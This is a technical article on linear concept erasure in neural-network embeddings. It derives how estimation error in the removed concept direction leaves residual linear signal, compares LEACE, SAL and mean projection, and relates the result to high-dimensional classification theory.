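# Estimation error in the concept subspace removed by linear erasers

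## What a linear eraser estimates, and why its guarantee is tied to the fitting sample

Concept erasure is a family of techniques for removing information about one chosen attribute, called the concept, from the vectors inside a neural network, while otherwise changing those vectors as little as possible. A network turns each input, such as a sentence, a photograph, or an X-ray, into a list of several hundred or thousand numbers. This list is the input's representation, or embedding, and it marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. Someone has to label inputs for the concept, for example by recording whether each biography describes a woman or a man. These labels are often easy to predict from the representation, even when nobody trained the network to predict them.

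People erase concepts for various reasons. A firm that screens job applications may want a model that cannot use gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) considers a hospital that shares embeddings of chest radiographs instead of the images, so that recipients can detect a collapsed lung but not learn that the patient has had a chest tube. Interpretability researchers erase a concept to see how much a model relied on it, as *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) does with parts of speech in language models.

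Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every possible predictor from recovering a concept is intractable without badly damaging the representation, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Much of the field therefore tries to block only linear predictors, which take a weighted sum of the coordinates and add a constant. A linear eraser is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift), fitted on labelled examples, that removes one or more directions from the representation so that linear predictors cannot recover the concept. The best linear erasers have a theorem that guarantees this, but the guarantee is exact only for the fitting sample, the labelled examples used to fit the eraser. On other data it is approximate, because the directions removed are estimated from finitely many examples and are always slightly off.

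### Why equal means are what matters

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, gave an early definition of the goal: a set of vectors is linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts the label better than guessing the majority class. Belrose and colleagues restated this for a random representation X with label Z, and in terms of loss. X linearly guards Z if no affine predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. (Squared error is convex in this sense, and so is the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.)

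They then proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the label. For a binary concept with a fraction p of positives and class means μ₁ and μ₀, the link between the two conditions is one line of algebra:

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

The vector δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the concept direction. With k classes, the differences between class means span a concept subspace of at most k − 1 dimensions.

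If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant one. With a convex loss, replacing the predictions within a class by their average never raises the expected loss (Jensen's inequality), and the average of a linear prediction over a class is the prediction at the class mean. Equal means therefore give every class the same prediction, which makes the averaged predictor constant. If Cov(X, Z) is not zero, some linear predictor does beat the best constant. In logistic regression, the best constant predictor has all weights at zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z) there, so a small step along Cov(X, Z) lowers the loss.

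The theorem concerns loss, so a linear rule can still classify better than chance when guardedness holds. For example, if one class is always at 0 on a line and the other is at 1 with probability 0.9 and at −9 with probability 0.1, both means are 0 and guardedness holds. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced sample correctly. Logistic regression would not produce that threshold, because its best fit here is a constant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, guardedness does imply that no linear rule beats chance.

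An affine map x ↦ Px + b therefore produces a guarded representation exactly when the matrix P sends the concept direction δ to zero (Pδ = 0), a condition that many matrices satisfy.

### Three erasers

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, introduced, is the simplest. Scale δ to unit length, call the result u, and subtract from each point its component along u:

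x ↦ x − (u·x)u

This map sends each point to the nearest point on the plane perpendicular to δ, so no other map onto that plane moves any point a shorter distance.

Spectral attribute removal, or SAL, comes from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. It starts from the cross-covariance matrix between representation and label and takes its singular value decomposition, which sorts directions in the representation by how strongly they co-vary with the label. SAL discards the first k directions and keeps the rest. If the columns of Ū are the directions kept, the map is

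x ↦ Ū Ūᵀ x

and what it minimises is the covariance with the label among the directions that remain. If k equals the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, nothing that co-varies with the label is left and guardedness follows. For a binary concept that rank is one, the single direction is δ, and SAL is the same map as mean projection.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) asks for the smallest edit. Among all affine maps that bring the covariance with the label to zero, it picks the one with the least mean squared distance between original and edited points. Its formula is

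x ↦ x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall mean, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ undoes it, and P projects onto the concept subspace as it appears after whitening. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the data identity covariance, so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate.

The LEACE map is usually a slanted projection, and a small example from Belrose and colleagues shows why. Let the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z be independent coin flips with values ±1, and let the second coordinate be X₁ + Z. Only the second coordinate contains information about Z. An orthogonal projection sets that coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. A slanted projection replaces it with X₁, which contains no information about Z, and the mean squared change is only 1. Guardedness determines only which direction is removed, so LEACE can project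 the points to wherever the mean squared change is smallest.

LEACE whitens with the total covariance Σ of the data, whereas the analysis of estimation error is easier with the within-class covariance Σ_w, the spread of points around their own class mean. For a binary concept the choice makes no difference. The LEACE formula then reduces to

x ↦ x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

and since Σ = Σ_w + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, the vectors Σ⁻¹δ and Σ_w⁻¹δ are multiples of each other (assuming Σ_w is invertible). The multiple cancels from the fraction. From here on, whitening means whitening with the within-class covariance.

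So for a binary concept, all three erasers send the same direction to zero. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same subspace, a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions on either output. The choice between mean projection and LEACE therefore doesn't affect such a classifier's predictions, and an error in the estimated direction harms both erasers equally.

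### What changes when sample averages go in

The formulas use population means and covariances, which are unknown in practice. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes the standard procedure as fitting the eraser on a labelled training set and then applying it to unlabelled points. Fitting replaces the population values with sample estimates. Mean projection uses the two class averages, SAL uses the empirical cross-covariance, and LEACE uses both the empirical cross-covariance and the empirical covariance. Each eraser therefore removes an estimate δ̂ instead of the δ specified in the theorem.

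The theorem still applies, but to the empirical distribution of the fitting sample, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n examples. The class means of this distribution differ by exactly δ̂. The eraser sends δ̂ to zero, so guardedness holds exactly on the sample. The population class means differ by δ, which the eraser sends to zero only if δ̂ points in the same direction.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, define guardedness for the distribution of the data and, separately, "empirical" guardedness for a finite dataset. They leave the precise guarantees of the empirical version to future research. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, likewise treat equal class means in a dataset as a condition on that sample alone.

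Jin and colleagues also point out how easily this misleads an audit that trains a classifier, called an attacker, to recover the concept from erased representations. If a logistic attacker is trained on the same sample used to fit the eraser, the gradient of its loss is zero at zero weights, so its weights stay at zero and it gives every input the same score. Erasure then looks perfect even when the auditor tests the attacker on fresh data, because a constant score can't distinguish between inputs there either. They call the result "only an algebraic sanity check".

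Two dimensions are enough to see the failure. Let the true class means be (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so that the true difference is δ = (2, 0). Suppose the averages in the fitting sample come out at (−1, −0.5) and (1, 0.5), which gives an estimated difference δ̂ = (2, 1). Mean projection removes the component along δ̂. On the fitting sample the difference between the class means becomes

(2, 1) − (5/5)(2, 1) = (0, 0)

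and the concept has apparently gone. In the population, the same map turns the true difference into

(2, 0) − (4/5)(2, 1) = (0.4, −0.8)

That vector has length √0.8, or about 0.89, so nearly half of the original distance of 2 remains. It points down and to the right, which is not the direction in which the classes originally differed most. No computation on the erased fitting sample can reveal the remaining difference, because the two means coincide there.

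### How much is 0.89?

That depends on how widely the points scatter. A gap of 0.89 between class means is enormous if each class has a standard deviation of 0.1 and hard to notice if it is 10. The natural unit is the within-class standard deviation, and whitening converts every direction to that unit at once. The separation s is the distance between the class means after whitening:

s = √(δᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ δ)

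It measures the strength of the concept. It is also the largest gap, in standard deviations, that any single linear score can produce between the two classes, so it is the right quantity to use when the attacker is linear. The residual separation r is what remains of it in the population after an estimated eraser is applied.

Experimenters usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. This is the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to the label has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC doesn't require a decision threshold, and its baseline stays at 0.5 however rare the positives are, so it can be compared across concepts of different frequency.

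Separation converts to AUROC if the scores within each class follow normal distributions of equal variance. Draw one positive and one negative. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference between their scores has mean s and variance 2, so it is positive with probability

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He and colleagues use the same relation. A separation of 0.1 gives an AUROC of about 0.53, a separation of 1 gives 0.76, and a separation of 3 gives 0.98.

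Suppose that both classes in the two-dimensional example are normal with unit variance in every direction. LEACE with this covariance is then the same as mean projection, so the example covers all three erasers. The original separation is 2, and the best linear score has an AUROC of 0.92. After erasure, r is 0.89, and an attacker who trains on plenty of new labelled data reaches an AUROC of 0.74. An attacker who trains on the fitting sample gets 0.5. The estimation error here is larger than most. With unit variance, an error of 1 in a single coordinate is typical of a sample with about two examples per class. Real fitting samples are much bigger, but real representations also have hundreds of coordinates, and the estimate can be slightly off in each.

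### Other reasons a concept survives

An attack on erased representations can succeed without any sampling error, because the concept may be encoded nonlinearly. For example, if one class lies on a small circle and the other on a larger circle with the same centre, the class means are equal and a linear eraser removes nothing, but the class can still be determined from the distance to the centre. The same problem can arise when four clusters lie in the four quadrants of a plane and opposite quadrants share a label. Ravfogel and colleagues used this arrangement to show that a four-way softmax classifier can identify the quadrant, and therefore the label, even though no linear predictor could find the label.

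Real representations contain plenty of such structure. Shao and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from word embeddings after SAL had removed 30 directions. In *Discovering concept editing algorithms with LLM agents*, the group d_model reports agent-designed erasers that beat LEACE against nonlinear attackers with equally small edits, so better methods can prevent some of this leakage. Leakage to nonlinear classifiers is a separate problem from a badly estimated mean.

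Experiments with held-out data, meaning examples from the same population that were not used to fit the eraser, can show whether its guarantee extends beyond the fitting sample. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models. A linear attacker trained and tested on the fitting sample always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On held-out photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Estimation error is the natural explanation for the linear attackers' excess over chance, while most of the neural networks' excess comes from nonlinear information.

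Some erasers target the wrong direction, mainly those that remove the weight vector of a trained classifier or regression. Jin and colleagues prove that one such removal can leave linear signal behind even when the population is known exactly. An implementation mistake can also produce the wrong direction. In the word-embedding experiment of Shao and colleagues, removing one direction did not reduce a linear classifier's perfect accuracy, but removing a second reduced it to 50.2%. That pattern would follow if the embeddings were not mean-centered and the label had one column per gender, because the first direction would then point towards the average word and the second would capture the difference between the genders. In that case, a larger fitting sample would only have made the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

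## How an error in the estimated direction becomes residual concept signal

Suppose that the eraser targets the right direction and its code is correct, so that sampling error is the only fault left. For a binary concept, the estimated difference between the class means is then the true difference plus noise:

δ̂ = δ + ξ

Here ξ is whatever the luck of the fitting sample added. Let P̂ be the orthogonal projection onto the line through δ̂. Mean projection applies I − P̂ to every point, and this map sends δ̂ to zero, so (I − P̂)(δ + ξ) = 0. Moving one term to the other side gives

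(I − P̂)δ = −(I − P̂)ξ

He and colleagues begin their own argument about finite samples with this identity. The left side is the gap between the class means that remains in the population. The right side is the noise, minus its component along the removed direction and with the sign reversed. An error along δ̂ doesn't contribute to the gap because the eraser deletes that direction, so the gap comes entirely from the rest of the noise.

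The two-dimensional example from the previous section had δ = (2, 0) and δ̂ = (2, 1), so ξ = (0, 1). The component of ξ along δ̂ is (0.4, 0.2), which leaves (−0.4, 0.8). Reversing the sign gives (0.4, −0.8), the same residual as before. The minus sign means the eraser has overcorrected. The positives in the fitting sample happened to lie too high on the second coordinate, so after erasure the positives in the population lie too low on it.

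Deleting a direction cannot help a linear attacker, because every linear score on the erased data was already available on the original data. Other corrections don't guarantee this. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem as the removal of a mean shift between two data sources. Its main example is a clinical sleep recorder and a wearable headband that recorded the same people on the same night. Someone who knows which device produced each recording can subtract δ̂ from one device's data instead of deleting a direction from both. The remaining gap is then −ξ, all of the noise, and nothing limits its size. When the shift was estimated from a single 30-second recording, subtraction left 48 times the original squared separation in new participants. Deletion left 0.96 times the original, so it removed very little of the separation but did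 not increase it.

### What a refitted attacker can reach

How much the residual gap helps an attacker depends on which linear scores the attacker can still compute. Write the eraser as x ↦ Mx + b, where M sends δ̂, and only the multiples of δ̂, to zero. An attacker who puts weights w on the erased representation computes

w·(Mx + b) = (Mᵀw)·x + constant

This is also a linear score on the original representation, with weights v = Mᵀw. These weights are always orthogonal to the estimated difference, because v·δ̂ = w·(Mδ̂) = 0. Every vector orthogonal to δ̂ can also be written as Mᵀw. If the representation has d dimensions, M has rank d − 1, so the vectors Mᵀw form a space of d − 1 dimensions. This space lies inside the space of vectors orthogonal to δ̂, which also has d − 1 dimensions, so the two are the same. The eraser therefore places only one constraint on the weights of a linear attacker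 who refits after erasure, v·δ̂ = 0.

The separation that a score v achieves in the population is the gap between its class means divided by its within-class standard deviation:

|v·δ| / √(vᵀ Σ_w v)

The attacker wants the largest value that the constraint allows. Whitening makes this easy to find. Replace v by a = Σ_w^(1/2) v, and replace δ and δ̂ by their whitened versions Σ_w^(−1/2) δ and Σ_w^(−1/2) δ̂. The dot products v·δ and v·δ̂ keep their values, and the denominator becomes the ordinary length of a. The problem is now to find the unit vector that is orthogonal to the whitened δ̂ and has the largest dot product with the whitened δ. The solution points along the part of the whitened δ that is orthogonal to the whitened δ̂. The length of that part is the residual separation:

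r = s · sin θ

The whitened δ has length s, the separation before erasure, and θ is the angle between the true and estimated differences after whitening with the true within-class covariance. Without the angle, the same result reads

r² = s² − (δᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ δ̂)² / (δ̂ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ δ̂)

In the two-dimensional example s is 2 and sin θ is 1/√5, which gives the 0.89 found earlier.

Aimoldin and colleagues reach the same formula in squared form, where sin²θ is the share of the squared separation that survives the deletion of one direction. They prove it as a special case of a result for all linear maps, which is that the surviving share depends only on which directions the map sends exactly to zero. Shrinking a suspect direction to a hundredth of its size removes nothing, because the attacker can multiply the corresponding weight by a hundred. Someone unsure of the direction therefore can't hedge by shrinking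 several candidates, since any candidate that isn't removed completely stays fully available to the attacker.

The identity for the noise also holds in whitened coordinates, so r is the length of the whitened noise after removal of its component along the whitened δ̂. It follows that r can exceed neither s nor the length of the whitened noise. Take noise of length 0.5 at right angles to δ, in whitened units. A concept with s = 5 then has r = 0.498, and a concept with s = 1 has r = 0.447. Although the first concept is five times as strong, almost the same amount of it survives, because a longer δ makes the same noise tilt the estimate by a smaller angle. With s = 0.2 the estimate is off by 68 degrees and r is 0.186, so erasure has barely touched the concept. (The average length of the noise depends on the dimension and the size of the fitting sample, which the next section works out.)

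### Why erasers that remove the same direction leak equally

The derivation used one fact about the eraser, that M sends δ̂ and nothing else to zero. Several erasers share this property. Up to a constant shift, they all have the form

x ↦ x − δ̂ (q·x), with q·δ̂ = 1

and they differ only in the vector q, which determines how much of δ̂ to subtract from each point. Mean projection takes q proportional to δ̂. LEACE takes q proportional to Σ̂⁻¹δ̂, where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance. Whatever q is, a point x that the map sends to zero must equal δ̂(q·x), which is a multiple of δ̂.

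Holstege and colleagues' eraser SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version of their paper) belongs to the same family. It removes one concept while keeping the covariance between the representation and a second label unchanged, for example removing gender from biographies while preserving what predicts the profession. For a binary concept, this means choosing q orthogonal to the estimated covariance with the second label. An error in that estimate affects only how well the eraser preserves the profession, because the leakage of gender still depends on δ̂ alone.

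This also explains Holstege and colleagues' theorem that retrained linear classifiers make identical predictions after any two such erasers. Both erasers let the classifier use the same set of scores, namely those with v·δ̂ = 0. Without regularisation, the training loss depends only on the scores. Both training runs therefore minimise the same loss over the same set, and they find the same classifier if the minimum is unique. Holstege and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing an invertible linear map that turns one eraser's output into the other's.

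Unlike an error in the estimated mean difference, an error in the estimated covariance does not change r. It does change q, and therefore how far the eraser moves each point and what else is lost. Aimoldin and colleagues prove that this holds for LEACE even when the fitting sample has fewer examples than dimensions, so that the estimated covariance has no inverse. LEACE then uses a pseudoinverse, and δ̂ is still the only direction it sends to zero.

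Their simulations show the two effects separately. They fitted mean projection, SAL and LEACE to 512 simulated samples in each of several settings, and all three removed the same direction every time. With 64 dimensions and 64 pairs of examples, each eraser left an average of 49% of the squared separation. If deleting one direction of unit variance counts as damage of 1, mean projection and SAL did damage of exactly 1, whereas LEACE's median was 2.13. The true within-class covariance was the identity, so LEACE fitted with the correct within-class covariance would also have done damage of 1, and the excess comes from estimating the covariance. LEACE's damage rose sharply when the number of examples was close to the number of dimensions.

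He and colleagues compared LEACE with SPLINCE on real embeddings of chest radiographs from three image models. The concept was the presence of a chest tube, and the label to preserve was a collapsed lung. The AUROCs of retrained linear classifiers differed between the two erasers by at most 0.003 when they fitted the erasers on one group of patients and applied them to others, and by at most 0.009 when they fitted the erasers on the embeddings to be released. Small differences are expected because the theorem predicts a difference of exactly zero only without regularisation, and they used logistic regression with a light penalty on large weights. After LEACE, a linear attacker who also knew the diagnosis beat chance by about 0.1 on new patients with the same diagnosis. Part of that 0.1 comes from a real association within each diagnosis rather than from sampling error, but the comparison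 doesn't depend on the source, because any linear signal that survives one eraser also survives another that removes the same direction.

With these erasers, a better covariance estimate or a better choice of q can reduce the damage to the representation, but only a better estimate of δ can reduce the leakage to a refitted linear attacker.

### Why the angle needs whitening

The angle between δ and δ̂ in the original coordinates is easier to compute than θ, but it can be badly misleading when some directions vary more than others. For example, two uncorrelated coordinates might have within-class standard deviations of 10 and 1. With a fitting sample of 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.2 standard deviations, which is 2 units on the first coordinate and 0.2 on the second.

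We compare two concepts, both with s = 2. One shifts the mean along the wide coordinate and the other along the narrow coordinate. In each case, we assume the noise is zero in the coordinate that the concept shifts and one standard error in the other.

| | Concept on the wide coordinate | Concept on the narrow coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| True difference δ | (20, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Estimated difference δ̂ | (20, 0.2) | (2, 2) |
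| Angle in the original coordinates | 0.6° | 45° |
| Share of the gap's length left by mean projection | 1% | 71% |
| Angle θ after whitening | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| Residual separation r | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The sampling luck and the leakage are the same in both cases, yet the original angles differ by a factor of almost 80. An auditor who looked only at those angles would approve the first eraser and reject the second. The second eraser leaves a larger gap than the first (1.41 versus 0.2), but the larger gap lies mostly in a direction where each class spreads over many units. The gap of 0.2 lies almost entirely along the narrow coordinate, where it is a fifth of a standard deviation.

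The raw gap isn't comparable between erasers. For the concept on the narrow coordinate, LEACE with the correct within-class covariance leaves a gap of 1.98, and mean projection leaves a gap of 1.41. But the spread within each class is also larger after LEACE, by the same proportion, and r is 0.20 for both.

The whitened angle also has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the units. Jin and colleagues stress that an invertible change of coordinates preserves every linear score but can change Euclidean angles and projections. Rescaling a coordinate, or mixing several, changes δ, δ̂ and Σ_w together, and the products in the formula for r² come out the same. So standardising the features before mean projection alters the damage but not the leakage. (The same isn't true of erasers that remove the weights of a regularised classifier, because their direction can itself depend on the coordinates.)

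Aimoldin and colleagues checked in simulation how far whitening accounts for uneven variance. In 64 dimensions, they concentrated most of the variance in a few directions and placed the mean shift along the direction of highest variance, the direction of lowest variance or a random one. They had derived their formula for the average surviving share for equal variance in every direction, and here they applied it using the whitened strength of the shift and the average whitened noise. Across 30 settings, its predictions were typically within 0.006 of the simulated share and always within 0.015.

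### From separation to AUROC

If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the conversion given earlier for s also applies to r. The best AUROC that any linear attacker can reach on the erased population is

AUROC = Φ(r/√2)

Some experiments report accuracy instead. Aimoldin and colleagues give the matching formula for equally common classes, in which the best possible accuracy is Φ(r/2).

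| Residual separation r | Best AUROC | Best accuracy, balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 52.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.556 | 54.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.584 | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 59.9% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 69.1% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 93.3% |

For small r, the AUROC is close to 0.5 + 0.28r, so it rises in proportion to r, not r². This matters when a paper reports the surviving share of the squared separation, because removing 99% of the squared separation still leaves a tenth of the separation itself. If the concept started at s = 3, then r is 0.3 and the AUROC can still reach 0.584.

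The conversion also works in reverse, from AUROC to separation. On the celebrity photographs of He and colleagues, the linear attackers' average held-out AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554 correspond to a separation of about 0.13 to 0.19. For a concept with s = 3, an error of roughly three to four degrees in the estimated direction would be enough to produce that separation. The true r is probably somewhat larger, because a real attacker must estimate the best weights from limited data and so falls short of the maximum AUROC. He and colleagues make the same point about their own AUROC formula, which they treat only as a rough upper reference.

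### Where the argument stops

Regularisation breaks the exact equality between erasers. A penalty on large weights depends on the attacker's coordinates, and LEACE and mean projection produce outputs in different coordinates. Jin and colleagues show that a plain quadratic penalty in one coordinate system corresponds to a different, direction-dependent penalty in another, so changing the overall strength of the penalty doesn't generally restore the match. Some regularisation may be unavoidable, because unregularised logistic regression has no best fit when a hyperplane separates the attacker's training examples perfectly. This happens easily when the examples are few and the dimension is high, and the theorem's uniqueness condition then fails. The ceiling still holds under regularisation, because the attacker still ends up with a linear score, and no linear score separates the classes by more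 than r.

The same ceiling applies to a fixed reader, a linear classifier whose weights were set before erasure and never refitted. How far below the ceiling it falls depends on the eraser, because its weights don't adjust to the new coordinates. The choice of eraser also affects what happens to other information. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B, without retraining its output weights, to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". A one-unit rise in a word's factual gender score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 15.7 in the original model, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE. All three erasers remove the same direction, and a classifier refitted without regularisation would have performed equally well after any of them.

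If the classes are normal with different covariances, the AUROC of the best linear score is still exactly Φ(r/√2), provided that the whitening uses the simple average of the two covariances. The pooled within-class covariance weights each class by its frequency, so it gives a slightly different number when the classes are unbalanced. Unequal covariances cause larger errors in the accuracy formula. Suppose that two equally common classes have the same mean on a line but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Then r is 0 and the AUROC of the coordinate is 0.5, but a single threshold classifies 62% of cases correctly, and a pair of thresholds, one on each side of the mean, classifies 74% correctly.

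Spread can account for much of the difference between two groups. In the sleep recordings, Aimoldin and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the data from each device and split the divergence between them into parts due to the means and the covariances. Within one person's night, the means accounted for a median of 76% of the divergence. Pooled over 85 people, they accounted for only 31%, so an eraser built from the exact δ would still leave the other 69%.

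Without normality, r may not determine the AUROC. In the earlier example with one class at 0 and the other at 1 or −9, r is 0, but the coordinate itself has an AUROC of 0.9.

The argument covers nonlinear attackers only when both classes are normal with the same covariance. The best possible classifier is then linear, so a neural network can't beat Φ(r/√2) either. Real embeddings don't meet this condition. On the chest radiographs, He and colleagues gave the attackers the diagnosis and tested how well they could detect a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. With one of the three image models, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.606 after LEACE, and a small neural network reached 0.771.

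## How the residual grows with dimension and shrinks with sample size

The angle θ in r = s · sin θ depends on unobservable noise in the fitting sample, but the typical size of θ follows from the number of examples and dimensions.

### Averaging over fitting samples

Suppose that the fitting examples are independent and that both classes have the same covariance Σ_w. The average of np positives then has covariance Σ_w/(np), and the average of n(1 − p) negatives has covariance Σ_w/(n(1 − p)). The noise ξ in the difference between the two averages has the sum of these as its covariance:

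Cov(ξ) = Σ_w/(np) + Σ_w/(n(1 − p)) = Σ_w/m, where m = n·p(1 − p)

The effective count m is n/4 for balanced classes. After whitening, the noise coordinates are uncorrelated, each with variance 1/m.

Now rotate the whitened coordinates so that the true difference δ lies along the first axis. Noise along that axis makes the estimate slightly longer or shorter but doesn't turn it. Noise along each of the other d − 1 axes pushes the estimate sideways, by a squared amount that averages 1/m. The squared length of the estimate is therefore about s² along the true direction and (d − 1)/m across it, which gives

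sin²θ ≈ (d − 1) / ((d − 1) + m·s²)

r² ≈ s²(d − 1) / ((d − 1) + m·s²)

The second formula is easier to read upside down:

1/r² ≈ 1/s² + m/(d − 1)

These formulas use a ratio of averages instead of the average of a ratio, which makes little difference when d is large. If the noise is normal, m times the squared sideways error has a chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. In 768 dimensions, its standard deviation is about 5% of its mean. For a strong concept, r then varies by about 2.5% from one fitting sample to the next, so an eraser fitted on a second sample of the same size would leave about as much signal as the first.

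### Three regimes

The residual depends on how m·s² compares with d − 1. If m·s² is much smaller, the estimate points in an almost random direction and erasure removes almost nothing. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, a concept with s = 2, and 100 fitting examples per class, m is 50, m·s² is 200, and 95% of the squared separation survives. The best linear AUROC falls from 0.921 to 0.916. In the fitting sample, the class averages lie about 9.3 whitened standard deviations apart. The eraser removes all of that distance, but most of it is noise.

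If m·s² equals d − 1, the angle is 45 degrees and half the squared separation remains. With balanced classes, this happens at n = 4(d − 1)/s², which is 767 examples for a concept with s = 2 in 768 dimensions. The highest AUROC a classifier can reach after erasure is then 0.84.

If m·s² is much larger than d − 1, the term 1/s² has little effect and r² approaches (d − 1)/m, regardless of the concept's strength. The next table shows r² approaching this limit in 768 dimensions with 10,000 balanced fitting examples.

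| Separation s | Best AUROC before | Angle θ | Residual r | Best AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.570 | 66° | 0.23 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 48° | 0.37 | 0.604 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 29° | 0.48 | 0.634 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 15° | 0.53 | 0.647 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 7.9° | 0.55 | 0.651 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 4.0° | 0.55 | 0.652 |

A stronger concept gives a smaller angle but no smaller residual. From s = 2 to s = 8, the angle falls by almost three quarters, while r rises slightly. Strong concepts are the easiest to erase in relative terms, but a linear attacker does slightly better after a strong concept is erased than after a weak one is. Comparing erasers only by the accuracy of their directions would miss this.

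In an appendix, He and colleagues derive the strong-concept limit, as an order-of-magnitude argument. They assume that δ is long relative to the noise, obtain (d − 1)/(n·p(1 − p)) for the squared residual, and convert it to an AUROC of

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n·p(1 − p))))

This is the formula above without the term 1/s². Omitting the term makes little difference for a strong concept, but for a weak one the formula can then give a residual larger than the original separation, which is impossible.

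### The same formula in the theory of classification

Statisticians studied this estimate long before anyone used it for erasure, because the difference between class averages is also a classifier. Someone who uses the whitened δ̂ as weights separates the classes on new data by s·cos θ. Since r is s·sin θ, Pythagoras gives

(separation achieved by the classifier)² + r² = s²

The squared separation that the estimated direction misses as a classifier equals the squared separation that remains when it is used as an eraser, so results about either use apply to the other.

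Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, analysed the low end of the scale for a classifier that weights each feature by its estimated mean difference and ignores correlations. Even if the sample gives each coordinate of the class means accurately, the errors add up over thousands of coordinates. Fan and Fan proved that, unless the signal is very strong, the classifier can do no better than random guessing on a problem that a perfect direction would solve completely. Their error bound contains the squared separation multiplied by n₁n₂/(dn), where n₁ and n₂ are the class sizes. Since n₁n₂/n is m, this product is m·s²/d, the quantity that separates the three regimes. If the direction classifies at chance, the identity above gives r = s, so erasure has removed none of the separation.

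Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, let the dimension and the sample grow together at a fixed ratio. For balanced classes with identity covariance, they found that having to estimate the class means multiplies the classifier's separation by

α/√(α² + γ)

where α is half the distance between the class means and γ is d/n. Substituting α = s/2 and n = 4m gives cos θ = s/√(s² + d/m), which matches the formula above except that d replaces d − 1. Their result for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that also whitens with an estimated covariance, has the same factor for a general covariance, provided that α is measured after whitening. It also has a second factor, √(1 − d/n), for the error in the covariance. That second cost falls on the classifier alone, since an error in the covariance doesn't change δ̂ or the residual.

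Dobriban and Wager report two origins for the identity-covariance case of the formula, both from 1967. One author traces it to unpublished work by Kolmogorov, and another to a paper that Raudys published in Russian. Raudys and Young (2004), in *Results in statistical discriminant analysis*, observe that Western statisticians didn't know most of the Soviet results on small training samples.

Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, took a different limit, in which the sample stays fixed while the dimension grows without bound. For a family of classifiers that includes the mean difference, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions approaches the square root of

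‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₂)/n₂)

where the trace tr(Σ) is the total variance of a class. With identity covariances, this again gives s²/(s² + d/m). A third limit, in which the dimension stays fixed and the sample grows, goes back to Efron in 1975. According to Dobriban and Wager, it produces a scaled chi-squared distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom, as in the derivation above.

Jung also ran simulations, which we can use to check the formula numerically. The classes were normally distributed with uncorrelated features, s was 3, and each class had 50 training examples, so m was 25. The formula predicts a classification error of Φ(−s·cos θ/2). Jung averaged the measured errors over 100 repetitions, with the mean difference spread over half the features. The last column shows the result of applying the identity to an eraser fitted on the same data.

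| Dimension | Predicted error | Jung's classifier | Residual r of an eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.7% | 14.7% | 2.06 |
| 400 | 18.4% | 19.4% | 2.40 |
| 800 | 24.1% | 24.7% | 2.65 |

The measured errors are slightly higher than predicted, as expected for a classifier that also has to estimate its threshold and a tuning parameter. No constant in the prediction was fitted to the measurements.

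Classification and erasure depend on the same angle, but classification tolerates much more error. If a concept has s = 5 and the estimated direction is off by 10 degrees, a classifier using that direction keeps 98% of the separation, and its accuracy on balanced classes falls from 99.4% to 99.3%. Erasing the same direction leaves r = 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.73. Jung's limit is an extreme case, because the signal there grows with the dimension. If the two classes have equal sizes and equal total variances, the classifier becomes perfect even though the angle never shrinks to zero, while the residual left by erasure grows without bound. High test accuracy for a direction is therefore poor evidence that removing it will erase the concept.

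### How many examples a target requires

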